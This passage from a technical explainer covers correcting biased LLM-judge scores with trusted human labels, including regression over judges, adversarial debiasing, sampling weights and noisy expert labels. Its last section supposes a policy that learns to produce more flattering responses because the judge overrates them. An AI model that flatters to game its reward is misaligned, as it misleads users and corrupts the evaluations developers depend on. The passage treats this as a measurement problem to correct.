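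Suppose 90% of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid items and 75% of the invalid ones, so it accepts 93.9% overall. As in noise-corrected GRPO, we can recover the true share by subtracting the false-positive rate from the acceptance rate and dividing by the retained signal $J$. Here $J = 0.96-0.75 = 0.21$, which gives $(0.939-0.75)/0.21 = 0.90$. Because $J$ is so small, an error of 1 point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of nearly 5 points in the estimated share.

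Jain and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting all 14 models and all 14 judges together. Their regression finds the valid share for each model and the error rates for each judge that best fit the 196 observed acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from any available human labels. The largest error was 15.8 percentage points without human labels and 1.2 points with human labels for five models. The best voting rule, which rejected an item if at least four judges did, had a largest error of 2.8 points.

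The comparison makes the regression look somewhat better than it is. Only six models had human labels. When five are used for fitting, the "largest" error is just the error on the one remaining model, averaged over the six ways of leaving one out. Guessing the average of the other five would give an error of about 2.3 points. The method also replaces random sampling with the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, and it could fail if a new model makes subtler mistakes.

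### Effects estimated from a judge's scores

Sometimes the goal is to estimate an effect, such as how much length improves quality. Suppose a regression on a judge's scores gives an effect of 0.5 per unit of length, but on the trusted subset the judge's errors rise by 0.3 per unit. Subtracting that bias gives a corrected effect of 0.2. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (Sanford, Ayers et al., 2025) describes this correction as a special case of prediction-powered inference and proposes an alternative for researchers who train the measuring model themselves.

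*Adversarial debiasing* trains a second model to predict the variable of interest (here, length) from the first model's errors, and trains the first model to be accurate while making that prediction fail. Sanford and colleagues tested this on satellite estimates of forest cover near roads in West Africa. The ordinary model exaggerated the relationship between roads and forest cover. Adversarial debiasing and simple subtraction both recovered the true relationship, and adversarial debiasing was more precise. In a simulation with artificial bias, however, subtraction worked better when there were few trusted labels.

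Individual adversarial runs were unstable, and some did worse than an ordinary model. If the penalty is too strong, the first model can avoid it by making random predictions. A judge trained this way to ignore length could still be biased towards confident wording, because the adversary only detects length.

### Drawing the trusted subset

Sending experts only the difficult cases, as developers are often tempted to do, can make the correction wrong. Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 0.70 for the new model, overstating it by 0.02 on the easiest 80% of comparisons and by 0.32 on the rest. The average overstatement is 0.08, so the true win rate is 0.62. If experts label only the hard comparisons, the correction subtracts 0.32 instead and gives $0.70 - 0.32 = 0.38$.

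Oversampling hard cases is fine if the developer knows the sampling probabilities and weights each trusted label by the inverse of its probability. With equal numbers of easy and hard comparisons, the unweighted correction is 0.17, but weighting each group by its true share brings it back to $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.08$. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) gives the general rule, which requires every item to have some chance of selection because no weight can make up for a group that experts never see.

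Using earlier votes to choose which pairs to compare, as some model rankings do, also breaks the assumption behind most of these methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for this case.

### Trusted labels that contain errors

The correction moves the estimate to match the trusted annotators' labels, including their errors. If they randomly flip 10% of their labels, a true win rate of 62% becomes 59.6%, however many labels they provide. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) reports much larger distortions in simulated regressions, where estimates of a true slope of 1 were too low by 0.41 to 0.85. Taking the majority of two annotators did not help, because both tended to err on the same difficult items.

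Their solution applies the debiasing step twice. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and experts label a random part of that sample. The expert labels correct the annotators' labels, which in turn correct the automated ones. Chew and Williams tested this on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, of which annotators labeled 10% and experts labeled a quarter of those. They estimated the slope relating being logged in to making personal attacks, which had a target value of −1.42. Correcting with the annotators' majority label left a bias of 0.33, while the two-step correction reduced it to 0.01. The two-step correction's typical error was 0.083, compared with 0.098 using the expert labels alone. The "expert" labels and the target came from a separate panel of crowdworkers, so the test shows only that the method recovers that panel's standard.

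Chew and Williams suggest having annotators label 10–20% of the data and experts settle 10–25% of that subset, mostly where annotators disagree. Experts must also check some of the cases where annotators agree, or errors that the annotators share will go undetected. When no error-free labels exist, *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) combines several fallible human annotations, but this requires assumptions that the sampling design cannot guarantee.

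### After the policy has moved

The correction also goes out of date as the policy changes, just as a verifier's measured error rates do. Suppose the judge overstates the win rate by 0.5 on flattering responses and is accurate on the rest. If 16% of responses are flattering, the average bias is 0.08 and the correction removes it. If training raises the share to 60%, the bias grows to 0.30, but the old correction still subtracts only 0.08.

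A reward model trained with the debiased loss can do better than a constant correction, because it can learn to reward flattery less. This requires enough flattering responses in the trusted subset. If 16% of responses are flattering, a subset of 500 contains about 80 of them, but if only 1% are, it contains about five. In the 1% case, reweighting the old labels to match a new policy that flatters 60% of the time would give those five labels 60% of the total weight. The developer therefore needs new trusted labels for responses sampled from the current policy or by envelope sampling.
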